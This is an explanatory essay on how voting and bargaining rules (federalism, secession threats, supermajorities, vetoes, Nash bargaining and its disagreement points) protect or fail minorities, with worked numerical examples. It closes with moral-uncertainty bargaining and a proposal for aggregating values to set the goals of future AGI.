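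Abizadeh concludes that political equality sometimes requires rules that give people formally unequal power, such as federalism. If the 30 minority members in the original three-issue example live in one region, and the constitution lets that region decide the third issue, each majority member gets 9 and each minority member gets 8, the same as in the Nash solution. This works only because the region controls the issue its people care about most. Control over the first issue instead would give each minority member only 1.

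The two arguments apply to different societies, so they conflict less than they seem to. McGann's is persuasive if parties form new alliances after every election, in which case special powers for a minority may let it win too often. Abizadeh's is stronger if religion or language decides nearly every vote, because a minority's legal right to build a new majority is then worth very little. A history of changing coalitions is some evidence that a minority can protect itself by voting, but only if that minority has sometimes been on the winning side.

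### Leaving the group

The strong member in the experiment could collect her 60 only if the talks collapsed. A minority that can leave the group, by contrast, keeps its outside option even if it loses a vote. In *Voting under the threat of secession*, Anesi and De Donder (2013) analyse a country whose voters choose a national policy knowing that a minority region may then try to leave. They show that the majority may vote for a policy more favourable to the minority in order to keep it in the country.

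In a simple case, the region could leave peacefully. Policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and each person loses one unit for every point between the policy and her ideal. One third of the people live in region B, where the median voter wants 80. The median voter in region A wants 35, and the median voter in the whole country, who lives in region A, wants 40. Government costs 16 per head in the united country. After a separation, each region would have to pay the same total cost alone, which is 48 per head in B and 24 in A.

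If B could not leave, the country would choose 40. At that policy, B's median voter is 40 points from her ideal. Separation would give her the policy she wants and cost her 32, so she would vote to leave. A national policy of 48 is 32 points from her ideal, which is just enough to keep her. Moving from 40 to 48 leaves the national median voter 8 worse off. But separation would leave her 13 worse off, since she would pay 8 more for government and live under a policy 5 points from her ideal. The country therefore votes for 48 and stays together.

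The threat to leave is effective, but, as under the deal-me-out rule, the minority gets only enough to make it stay. Its median voter is no better off than she would be after separation, and the rest of the benefit from unity goes to others.

The option to separate also favours larger minorities. If region B had only one fifth of the population, government would cost its people 64 more per head after separation. That is more than they could gain from a better policy, so they would have no credible threat. A minority scattered across every town may have no credible threat either, whatever its size, because it has no territory of its own.

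In the version that Anesi and De Donder study in most detail, the majority would resist a secession by force. Whether the country stays together depends on how much the minority demands and how much the majority is willing to concede. A better chance of winning independence increases both, as does a larger minority, so neither necessarily makes conflict more likely. They cite one study that found more secessionist conflict where minorities were relatively larger, and two that found no significant effect.

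The concessions in this model come from power, so Rawls's objection to threat advantage applies to them too. Groups can also have power outside the vote without threatening to leave. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, notes that some limits on majorities protect ethnic or religious minorities, while others protect militaries, monarchies or religious authorities with considerable power of their own. A majority might concede to an army for much the same reason that it concedes to a region.

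In Anesi's (2012) model, two sides may fail to agree even when both would benefit from staying together, because the government knows more than the minority's leader about what separation would bring. If the government warns that independence would be a disaster and offers little, the minority cannot tell whether the warning is a bluff, and secession follows. A majority that wants to keep the country together may therefore adopt rules that protect the minority in advance, so that the government can no longer gain by bluffing.

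## Do supermajority and veto rules protect minorities or the status quo?

A majority that wants to protect a minority in advance can make changes harder to pass. A supermajority rule requires a set share of the votes above one half to pass a proposal, and a veto lets one voter or group block it. Both help a minority that wants to prevent a change, but they also make it harder for a minority that suffers under the existing arrangements to change them.

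### How many votes it takes to block a change

If there are n voters and a proposal needs q votes, any n − q + 1 voters can block it, because only q − 1 remain if they all refuse. In a group of 100, the common rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Can the 30 block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | No |
| Three fifths | 60 | 41 | No |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | No |
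| Three quarters | 75 | 26 | Yes |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | Yes |

A two-thirds rule therefore does not protect the 30 people in the division example. They would need a threshold of at least 71 votes, and a minority of 10 would need at least 91.

Even at a threshold of 71, the 30 have a veto only if they all vote together. The 70 are one vote short, so they can offer a private favour to one member of the minority and leave the other 29 with nothing. At a threshold of 80, they would have to win over ten people, which is harder to do quietly.

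A minority also can't win a change by blocking. Suppose last year's budget continues unless the group passes a new one, and last year all the money went to project A. To move any money to project B, the minority of 30 needs 21 allies under majority rule and 41 if the threshold is 71. The higher threshold gives them a veto, but it doesn't help them here because the majority is content with last year's budget and has no proposal for them to block.

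A higher threshold can even take away influence that a small group already has. Suppose there are three camps of 40, 35 and 25. Under majority rule, any two of them can pass a budget, so each is a useful ally. Under a two-thirds rule, the 40 and the 35 are the only pair that can pass one, and the 25 can't block it. If the threshold rises to 76, a budget needs all three camps, so the 25 can block it too and become as powerful as the largest camp.

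### The case for demanding rules

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock make the classic case for requiring more than a simple majority. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows what the votes will be about or which side she will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they have her weigh two kinds of cost.

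External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, since she can then refuse anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people who have to agree, steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs only some of the votes, its supporters can replace anyone who asks for too much, but if it needs all of them, each person can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal.

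She should choose the rule with the lowest total cost. With some invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Votes needed out of 100 | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 67 | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| 80 | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Two thirds is best here, but Buchanan and Tullock don't recommend one rule for every decision. If a decision could take away people's property or other established rights, external costs stay high until nearly everybody has to agree, so the threshold should be close to unanimity. One example in *The Costs of Decision-Making* is a rule in some American towns that lets 20 per cent of the property owners in an area block an exception to the zoning plan. Getting the other 80 per cent to consent is much easier than getting everyone to, because no single owner can hold out for a huge payment.

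*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Unanimity wouldn't prevent worthwhile changes, because the winners could compensate the losers. Suppose smoke from a factory dirties the neighbouring houses. The town could tax the residents to pay for equipment that removes the smoke. If clean air is worth more to the residents than the equipment costs, everyone can agree to this.

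But the residents have to pay only because the factory starts out free to pollute. If it needed their permission to emit smoke, the factory would have to pay them under the same unanimity rule. Unanimity protects people from becoming worse off than they are now, whether or not their current position is fair.

In *Political Argument* (1965), Brian Barry objected that a unanimity rule favours whoever likes the status quo. In Braithwaite's example of two musicians, if both may play whenever they like until they agree on a schedule, Matthew, who prefers noise to silence, can veto any limit on playing. If neither may play until they agree, Luke can veto Matthew's trumpet. Each man has one veto in both cases, but the starting rule determines whose position is stronger. Barry also pointed out that people can use a veto to extract payment for consenting to a project that does them no harm, and that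 some worthwhile projects will fail as a result.

### Why a simple majority might be best

The case for a high threshold also depends on how much worse it is to have an unwanted policy imposed than to miss out on a wanted one. Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), argued that a community should require a simple majority of its members to agree before it imposes a policy. Taylor, in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969), proved that majority rule is the only rule that minimises how often a person can expect to lose, either because a proposal she supports fails or one she opposes passes.

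If k people out of n support a proposal, passing it satisfies k people and rejecting it satisfies n − k. Someone who is equally likely to be any member of the group therefore has the best chance of getting her way if the larger side wins. In a group of five where each person independently supports a proposal with a probability of one half, she gets her way about 69 per cent of the time under majority rule, 63 per cent if a proposal needs four votes, and 53 per cent under unanimity.

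The theorem assumes that a voter doesn't know which side she will be on, so it doesn't apply to a member of a persistent minority, who does know.

It also assumes that both ways of losing are equally bad. Suppose instead that an unwanted policy does c times as much harm as the lack of a wanted one. Passing a proposal then does less harm than rejecting it only if k is greater than c × (n − k), which means that the share of supporters must exceed

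c/(1 + c)

If an unwanted policy is twice as bad as a missed one (c = 2), the right threshold is just above two thirds. If it is nine times as bad (c = 9), the threshold is just above 90 per cent. A rule that lets the minority of 30 block the majority of 70 is justified only if an unwanted policy is at least 7/3 times as bad as a missed one.

This is a good reason to require more votes for taking away a liberty than for building a road. But the same reasoning can favour change. If the supporters of a reform have twice as much at stake as its opponents, c is one half, and a third of the votes should be enough. Few constitutions contain such a rule, partly because another third could then vote to reverse the reform.

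*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* tested experimentally whether people choose thresholds this way. Participants picked a voting rule before they knew how much they would gain or lose from changing the status quo. When one side was likely to feel more strongly, they adjusted the rule in the right direction but stayed too close to rules that treated both sides alike, so minorities got too little protection and the groups lost a substantial part of the possible benefits. People may therefore underuse supermajority rules that would help, though this finding concerns cases where participants know who is likely to have strong preferences.

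### Which minority gets the protection?

A vote threshold applies in the same way to vulnerable and powerful minorities. For this reason, Schwartzberg calls supermajority rules a blunt instrument in *Counting the Many*, and argues that they can obstruct new rights as easily as they preserve old ones. The Equal Rights Amendment to the United States Constitution needed ratification by 38 states but had only 35 by the 1982 deadline. Seven more votes in three state senates would have been enough. In British Columbia's 2005 referendum, a new electoral system won 57.7 per cent of the vote but failed because it needed 60.

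Schwartzberg also describes how a majority of California's voters took away a right in 2008, when they passed Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, with 52.3 per cent of the vote. A 60 per cent threshold would have saved same-sex couples' right to marry, but if the ban had already been in the constitution, the same threshold would have protected it.

She also objects to supermajority rules on principle. She argues that democracies should presume that citizens' judgements have equal merit, and that a rule that lets 30 opponents defeat 70 supporters gives more weight to the judgement of the 30. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* suggests a reply. According to a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, including anonymity (treating all voters alike) and neutrality (treating both outcomes alike). An ordinary supermajority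 rule isn't neutral, because it favours the status quo over change, but it still satisfies anonymity.

The reply works if people are sometimes for the status quo and sometimes against it. If the same people always benefit from the status quo, favouring it favours them. Schwartzberg herself allows exceptions, such as juries and a limited set of civil and political rights. A wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrongful acquittal, and the ratio c measures this kind of difference.

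McGann, who thinks majority rule best protects the worst-off minority, also argues that raising the threshold can't improve the worst outcome a voter could be stuck with, and may make it worse. A voter is stuck with an outcome if she can't find enough allies to replace it with something they all prefer. If she is stuck with an outcome when a change needs 51 votes, she is still stuck with it when a change needs 67, and other outcomes become stuck as well. Someone who knew nothing about her future position and wanted to avoid the worst outcome should therefore choose majority rule.

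This is a good argument for people who can't tell what the status quo will be. Over the life of a constitution they often can't, because new technology or a new court can change the effect of an unamended law. The argument is less persuasive for a minority that already has a valuable right and faces a united majority. That minority can't find 21 allies to restore the right once it is gone, so it would do better with a rule that lets it keep the right.

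### What a veto is worth in a bargain

Nash bargaining gives every party a veto, so it has the same bias towards the no-deal outcome. A veto guarantees that its holder gets at least her disagreement payoff, but it doesn't determine how the parties divide the surplus. Buchanan and Tullock use the term "bargaining range" for the gap between the worst deals each side would accept, and they expect people to waste time and effort competing over it.

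In Sen's example, the employer and the worker can each veto a deal. If either does, he still gets 80 of the 100 and she gets nothing. She can refuse an offer of 5, but she then loses the 5. Threat advantage therefore persists under a unanimity rule. A group that moves from majority rule to unanimity restores the advantage of a strong fallback, which majority voting can cancel.

A weak minority may still gain from the change. When only project A had a fallback of 40, the minority of 30 got 18 under Nash bargaining by headcount. That is unfair by Rawls's standard but better than losing the vote and getting nothing. When the minority's project had that fallback instead, they got 58, so a veto helps a strong minority far more than a weak one.

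A veto held by only one party protects that party and also gives it a bargaining advantage. Kagel and colleagues (2010) ran a bargaining experiment with groups of three in which one player could block any majority decision. Miller and Vanberg (2014) report in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* that the player with the veto received a larger share, both when proposing and when responding to proposals. The groups also took longer to agree.

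### How much delay does unanimity cause?

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that people bargain harder when everyone has a veto. In their experiment, 48 Oxford students divided 20 pounds in groups of three, and the sum shrank by 10 per cent after each failed round. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. They played 15 games for money, with new groups each time.

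Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because a proposal needs more votes under unanimity, but individuals were also more willing to refuse offers under that rule. People rejected offers of about 30 per cent, in theory just enough to win their votes, 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. A person who refuses under majority rule risks being left out of the next proposal, which can't happen under unanimity.

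Unanimity caused more delay, but it also gave players a good deal of protection. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30 per cent, while in the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals gave one player nothing. A failed first round cost only a tenth of the money, so the extra failures under unanimity reduced the average total by less than 2 per cent. Most people would probably accept that loss if they didn't know whether they would be the one left out.

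In the later experiment, a failed round cost half the money, and 101 students played in groups of three or seven:

| Group size | First proposals passed under majority rule | First proposals passed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 88% | 74% |
| Seven | 75% | 67% |

In groups of three, failed first rounds would then cost about 13 per cent of the total on average under unanimity and 6 per cent under majority rule. The gap was no larger in groups of seven, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity to cause especially long delays in large groups. The effect of unanimity was only weakly significant, at the 10 per cent level, once Miller and Vanberg allowed for students in the same session influencing one another. The Bilbao experiment found a much wider gap, but its players had unequal disagreement payoffs.

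These figures don't show that unanimity must be slow. The students Miller and Vanberg studied couldn't talk to each other, and the researchers expected more delay if people could announce their demands beforehand. But when Agranov and Tergiman (2016) let players communicate, the costly delays under unanimity disappeared and the players divided the money more equally, according to a summary by Miller and colleagues.

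Delay is sometimes useful too. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) concerns groups that don't know how large their future budget will be. In theory, majority rule can lead to inefficient outcomes, but unanimity never does. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction. Under majority rule, someone who fears being excluded from a later agreement may vote for a small budget now, even though the whole group would do better to wait.

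### Representatives who prefer the status quo

High thresholds can also lead voters to choose representatives who are more attached to the status quo than they are, as Harstad found in *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (2010).

Suppose 100 districts must all approve a project worth 6 to each of them, and their representatives share the gains equally through side payments. If one district sends a representative who values the project at only 1, the representatives' average value falls to 5.95, and the others have to pay him 4.95 to bring him up to that average. His voters, who value the project at 6, end up with 10.95. Every district has the same incentive to send a reluctant representative, but if they all send people who slightly dislike the project, the representatives will reject it even though it is worth 600 to the districts in total.

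Under a lower threshold, a district does badly to choose a reluctant representative, because whoever assembles the majority will leave him out and tax the district. Harstad (2008) concludes in his draft of the article that unanimity would select the right projects if the districts voted for themselves, but that a lower threshold is better when they send representatives. He notes that the Council of the European Union, which usually needs unanimity or a supermajority, has a reputation for resisting change more than the European Parliament does. This fits the model but hardly tests it, since national governments have other reasons to resist European laws.

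Simple majority rule doesn't remove the problem either. Klumpp (2010) shows that voters may still elect cautious representatives as insurance against extreme policies, especially if districts want very different things. Still, a minority that seeks reform under a high threshold needs more votes, and the representatives casting them may be less open to change than their own voters.

### Calhoun and the slaveholders' veto

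John C. Calhoun, a U.S. senator from South Carolina, developed the best-known theory of group vetoes in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death. He argued that the government should act only with the consent of each major interest in society, a system he called the concurrent majority. He expected the need for agreement to make the groups compromise, as it does on a jury.

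The minority he wanted to protect was the slaveholding South. The Senate gave every state two seats, and for decades Congress kept the numbers of free and slave states equal, so the South had something close to a veto on national legislation until the 1850s. Enslaved people could not vote, though they were the majority in South Carolina, about 385,000 of the 669,000 people in the 1850 census. The South's near-veto protected slaveholders from the rest of the country, including their power over most of the people in South Carolina.

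A veto would not have freed the enslaved, because slavery was the status quo and they would have needed the slaveholders' consent to end it. This weakens a possible defense of Calhoun's theory, that slavery corrupted a sound principle and a true concurrent majority would have included the enslaved.

The filibuster raised the same problem after slavery ended. Under the present rule, a minority of United States senators can prolong debate until three fifths of the Senate votes to end it. According to *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the filibuster protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. Its opponents often point out that senators used it to obstruct civil rights laws, a history Schwartzberg calls shameful.

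### The petition of concern in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's 1998 peace settlement gave vetoes to two communities with a history of violent conflict. Members of its Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, any 30 of the 108 members could sign a petition of concern to require cross-community support for a proposal. The proposal then needed either a majority of all votes, including majorities of both the unionists and the nationalists who voted, or 60 per cent of all votes, including at least 40 per cent of the voting members from each community.

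The designers meant petitions to stop either community from dominating the other, but the Act let members petition against almost anything. Members lodged well over a hundred petitions between 2011 and 2016, far more than in the earlier Assemblies. The Democratic Unionist Party then had 38 seats, so it could lodge a petition alone. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had 29 and needed one signature from outside the party.

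In November 2015, the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by a narrow majority, but a Democratic Unionist petition blocked it. Earlier that year, nationalists and their allies had used a petition to stop a welfare bill. The marriage vote shows the limits of protecting only the minorities on a fixed list. Same-sex couples were also a minority, but they had no veto, and they wanted to change the existing law. They gained the right to marry in 2020 only because the United Kingdom's Parliament, where a simple majority was enough, had legislated for Northern Ireland. Members who register as "other" also have less influence in a cross-community vote, because their votes count only towards the overall total.

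Two later changes made the veto harder to use. The Assembly shrank to 90 seats in 2017, and no party has since won the 30 seats it would need to petition alone. A 2022 Act then required signatures from at least two parties. Members must also wait 14 days and then confirm the petition, and they can no longer use one against a bill at its second stage or a motion about a member's conduct. These reforms reduce the power of a single large party while keeping a veto for concerns that several parties share, but they make it harder for a community to defend itself if one party represents nearly all of it.

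### Consensus in world trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), have made most decisions by consensus. A proposal passes if no member at the meeting formally objects, so the smallest country has the same formal veto as the United States. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), the legal scholar Richard Steinberg asked why the outcomes still favoured the most powerful members.

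His main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO in 1995. Many developing countries had resisted new rules on intellectual property and services. Under the old GATT they could have refused those rules and kept their guaranteed access to American and European markets. The United States and the European Community therefore decided to withdraw from the old agreement and join a new one, which other countries had to accept as a single package. A country that refused the package would lose its guarantees under the old agreement.

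Suppose the old agreement was worth 20 to a developing country and the new package was worth 15. The country would have vetoed the package if a veto had preserved the old agreement. But once the large economies were ready to leave it, a veto might be worth only 5, so the country consented. It kept its veto throughout and got more than its disagreement payoff, but it ended up worse off than before the negotiations.

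According to Steinberg, consensus still had some value for weaker countries. Powerful countries needed to learn what the others would accept, and the appearance of equality made the results more legitimate. But the right to refuse a new agreement could not stop the countries with the largest markets from leaving the old one.

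## Which no-deal outcome should a hypothetical bargain be measured from?

When countries negotiate, what happens without a deal is a fact, even if the strongest country can change it. But an arbitrator calculating a hypothetical bargain has to choose the no-deal outcome, called the disagreement point, and that choice largely determines which party is strong.

### Four starting points

In the division and three-issue examples, the arbitrator could start from any of these:

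- A neutral zero: the budget stays unspent and the issues stay undecided.
- Random dictatorship: one person, drawn with equal chances, decides everything.
- Equal slices: each person gets a hundredth of the budget to spend and, where an issue can't be divided, a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding it.
- The status quo: existing arrangements continue. Suppose last year's budget gave 20 to project A, 60 to project B and 20 to a project nobody wants any more, and the minority currently has its way on the second and third issues.

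If each group's bargaining weight is its share of the population, the results are as follows, with the majority's payoff first:

| Starting point | Division, no deal | Division, Nash solution | Three issues, no deal | Three issues, Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral zero | 0, 0 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 9, 8 |
| Random dictatorship | 70, 30 | 70, 30 | 7, 3 | 9, 8 |
| Equal slices | 70, 30 | 70, 30 | 7, 3 | 9, 8 |
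| Status quo | 20, 60 | 34, 66 | 5, 9 | 5, 9 |

If the bargain is measured from the status quo, the 30 get almost two thirds of the budget because they would do well if last year's budget continued. They also keep both of their issues, since any change would leave one side worse off.

The other three starting points give the same results here, but their results can differ when the minority is smaller. Suppose the groups in the three-issue example have 90 and 10 members. If the bargain is measured from a neutral zero, the minority is just large enough to win the third issue for certain and get 8. If it is measured from random dictatorship, the majority can expect 9 without a deal, which is as much as it would get by conceding the third issue. The Nash solution therefore gives the minority only about a one-in-five chance of winning that issue, for an expected payoff of 1.7. The minority would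 need 28 of the 100 members to be certain of winning it under random dictatorship.

Equal slices and random dictatorship can also lead to different results. If a project is useless with less than 40, the minority's slices are worth nothing to it, and the Nash solution shifts from 70 and 30 to 91 and 9 on average. Random dictatorship would still give 70 and 30, because a minority dictator could spend the whole budget on B. But if each extra unit of money does less good than the one before, slices can be better for the minority. If each camp's payoff is ten times the square root of what its project gets, slices give A 70 and B 30, and no other division is better for both camps. Starting from random dictatorship, the Nash solution gives A 79 and B 21. The majority's size raises both its no-deal payoff and its bargaining weight in that calculation. With equal weights, the split would be about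 72 to 28.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Philosophers have examined this choice in work on moral uncertainty, where the parties to the bargain are moral theories. Someone might have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 60 per cent in one theory and 40 per cent in another that gives the opposite advice. In 2009 Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) also develops this analogy.

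*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) leaves out the voting and uses the weighted Nash solution, with each theory's credence as its bargaining weight. The main rival method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies the score each theory gives an option by the theory's credence, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Like the utilitarian rule for people, this method needs a common scale, and it is unclear how to compare a unit of wrongness in one theory with a unit in another.

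The Nash solution needs no common scale, but it needs a disagreement point, and because the bargain between moral theories is hypothetical, there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates. The first combines the worst available outcome for each theory, even if no single option is that bad for all of them. The second is random dictatorship, in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. The third is something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They find none uniquely compelling.

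One of their examples shows why the worst outcome is a risky place to start. A grant-maker is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans do, and receives four applications:

| Application | Value if all animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
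| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiment, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the other three options. Suppose the grant-maker gives both theories equal credence. Without the rat experiment, the theories' worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and disease eradication has the largest Nash product, 5 × 9 = 45. With it, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, and the product is 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication but 60 × 10 = 600 for cash to the poor, so the bargain selects cash. The difference between 10 and 15 hardly matters when both are so far above −50.

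Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring any option that is worse than another according to one theory and no better according to any. Random dictatorship also avoids it, since neither theory ranks the rat experiment first. If the bargain is measured from random dictatorship, the grant-maker would choose disease eradication with a probability of 78 per cent and leaflets otherwise, whether or not anyone had proposed the experiment.

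Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, adopt random dictatorship as the disagreement point. Its other attractions are that it requires only the credences and each theory's favourite option, and that it fits a result in the paper. If two theories disagree about two options and the bargain starts from the worst outcome for each, the Nash solution is itself random dictatorship.

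### How theories with little credence fare

Greaves applies the method to someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, but has a 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. If they maximised expected choiceworthiness, they would probably not eat meat, because so much is at stake if the less likely theory is right. Under random dictatorship, they would eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent. With only two options, no other lottery is better according to both theories, so the Nash solution is the same lottery.

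A theory with little credence can do better when there is something to trade. In another example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. A utilitarian theory cares mostly about extinction and a common-sense theory mostly about not killing. The utilitarian value comes first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
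|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny gives the theories equal credence and considers the two decisions together, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision it ranks as more important. But if she treats the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how many decisions she considers together the problem of small worlds. The same problem arose when the 70 and the 30 settled three issues separately.

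The disagreement point makes a big difference if Jenny has only 10 per cent credence in the common-sense theory. The Nash solution still rules out the killing if the bargain is measured from the worst outcome for each theory, but allows it with a probability of about 70 per cent if the bargain is measured from random dictatorship. In that case, the utilitarian theory's expected payoff without a deal is 8 out of 10, so it has little reason to make concessions.

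A no-deal outcome that is poor according to the more likely theory can also give a very unlikely theory complete control. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which all their money should go to reducing insect suffering. That theory assigns this a value of 1 and everything else, including no deal, a value of 0. The theory with 99 per cent credence assigns 100 to the insect project and 101 to an ordinary charity. If no deal is worth 0 on the likely theory, the Nash solution gives all the money to the insect project. If no deal is worth 99, the insect project gets the money with a probability of only 2 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such cases, but are unsure whether real cases meet it. They still find bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

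Greaves also points out that the Nash method is almost useless if the person gives any credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The gain on that theory is zero for every outcome, so the product is also zero. An arbitrator who bargains on behalf of people could leave out anyone who is indifferent between all the outcomes.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that Nash bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the one that puts theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. Besides the problem of small worlds, they objected that Nash bargaining is indifferent between splitting a donation and tossing a coin to decide where all of it goes. Many people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the coin toss. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach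 to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), instead calls it an open question which method is better.

### Giving each theory its own money

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start by dividing a person's resources among imagined representatives of moral theories, in proportion to the person's credence in each theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. If Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so she splits her donation in proportion to her credences.

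In another case, Jane is torn between a theory that wants more people to be born and one that wants fewer. If she funds both a fertility charity and a contraception charity, they cancel each other out. Both theories see some value in bed nets that prevent malaria. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria:

value to the first theory = 10f − 10c + 3m

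value to the second theory = −10f + 10c + 3m

With equal credences, the representatives would get 0 each without a contract, so they agree to spend everything on bed nets and get 3 each.

Suppose Jane's credences are 70 and 30 per cent. Without a contract, the first theory gets 7 − 3 = 4 and the second gets −4, so the first theory's representative will no longer accept 3. The Nash solution with equal weights then puts about 34 per cent of the money into fertility and 66 per cent into bed nets. The larger share gives the first theory a threat advantage because its representative can use the money to undo what the other does. Equal ownership wouldn't create this advantage if each owner's spending didn't affect the others, as with deworming and soup kitchens.

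Modellers must also decide whether to allow this kind of pressure. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by the research organisation Rethink Priorities to its software for comparing these approaches, raises the question of whether moral views should be able to extort concessions from one another and, if not, how a model could prevent it. The guide also notes that bargaining is a more literal description of a charity, whose members actually control resources, than of one person's beliefs.

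If a decision can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals its credence. The theories' representatives can make contracts before the draw. In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts the animals equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so their representatives agree to block neither.

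Sometimes there is no such deal. Suppose Jane has 10 per cent credence in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. Under the lottery, she would push him one time in ten. The three philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable. Their alternative is to choose whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, so she would never push him. That rule is reasonable for theories, since credence measures how likely a theory is to be right and never acting on a theory is not unfair to anyone. If a group of 70 people disagreed with a group of 30, however, the rule would give the 70 every decision on which no deal was possible.

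Kaczmarek and colleagues also reply to the problem of small worlds by arguing that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of her life, but Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should. This is a sensible answer for one person, but when people bargain, someone has to decide which issues to negotiate together, and a minority with only one strong concern needs other issues to trade.

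### The Deep Democracy exchange

John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025) proposes a process for choosing the goals of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The process would be sensitive to everything each person values, so that 51 per cent of people couldn't simply impose their wishes on the rest and unusual values would keep some place in the future.

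In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how this would work if 1 per cent of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49 per cent wanted to spread nature and 50 per cent cared about neither. John favoured something like Nash bargaining, in which everyone would rate the possible outcomes from 1 to 10 and the system would choose the one with the highest product of ratings. Where people wanted exactly opposite things, the 1 per cent would only slightly offset the 49 per cent's influence. But a compromise would often exist, such as spreading nature without sentient animals or with measures to improve the animals' lives. He also wanted people to bargain over all their values at once, so that they could give way on what mattered less to them.

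The rating scale affects how much protection the 1 per cent would get. Suppose that in a group of 100, 49 people rate ordinary wild nature at 10 and a version with less suffering at 9. One person, who cares about the animals, rates ordinary nature at 1 and the version with less suffering at 10, and the other 50 are indifferent. Switching to the version with less suffering multiplies the product of everyone's ratings by 10 because of the one person, but divides it by about 175 because of the 49, so ordinary nature wins. The version with less suffering would win only if the 49 rated it above about 9.5. If the scale started at 0 and the one person gave ordinary nature a 0, its product would be 0, and the version with less suffering would win even if the 49 rated it several points below ordinary nature. The bottom of the scale therefore matters in much the same way as a disagreement point.

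One of the builders of Rethink Priorities' moral parliament replied that their results had been very sensitive to the choice of default, and that anyone who was happy with the default got disproportionate bargaining power. For example, people who think it wrong to create new people have no reason to make a deal if the default is no future at all, and people who like things as they are can hold out if the default is the status quo.

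The builders at first let each moral view spend its own share of the budget if there was no deal. Each view often had projects that suited it very well, so every change from this outcome left some view worse off, and the builders found few good compromises. When they measured from a neutral zero instead, they found compromises, but many views would have done better spending their own share.

The reply illustrated the problem with two worldviews and two options. The first worldview cares about suffering everywhere, while the second cares mainly about what happens nearby:

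| Starting point | Gains from option A | Product for A | Gains from option B | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2, 10 | 20 | 4, 6 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002, 12 | About 120,000 | 10,004, 8 | About 80,000 |

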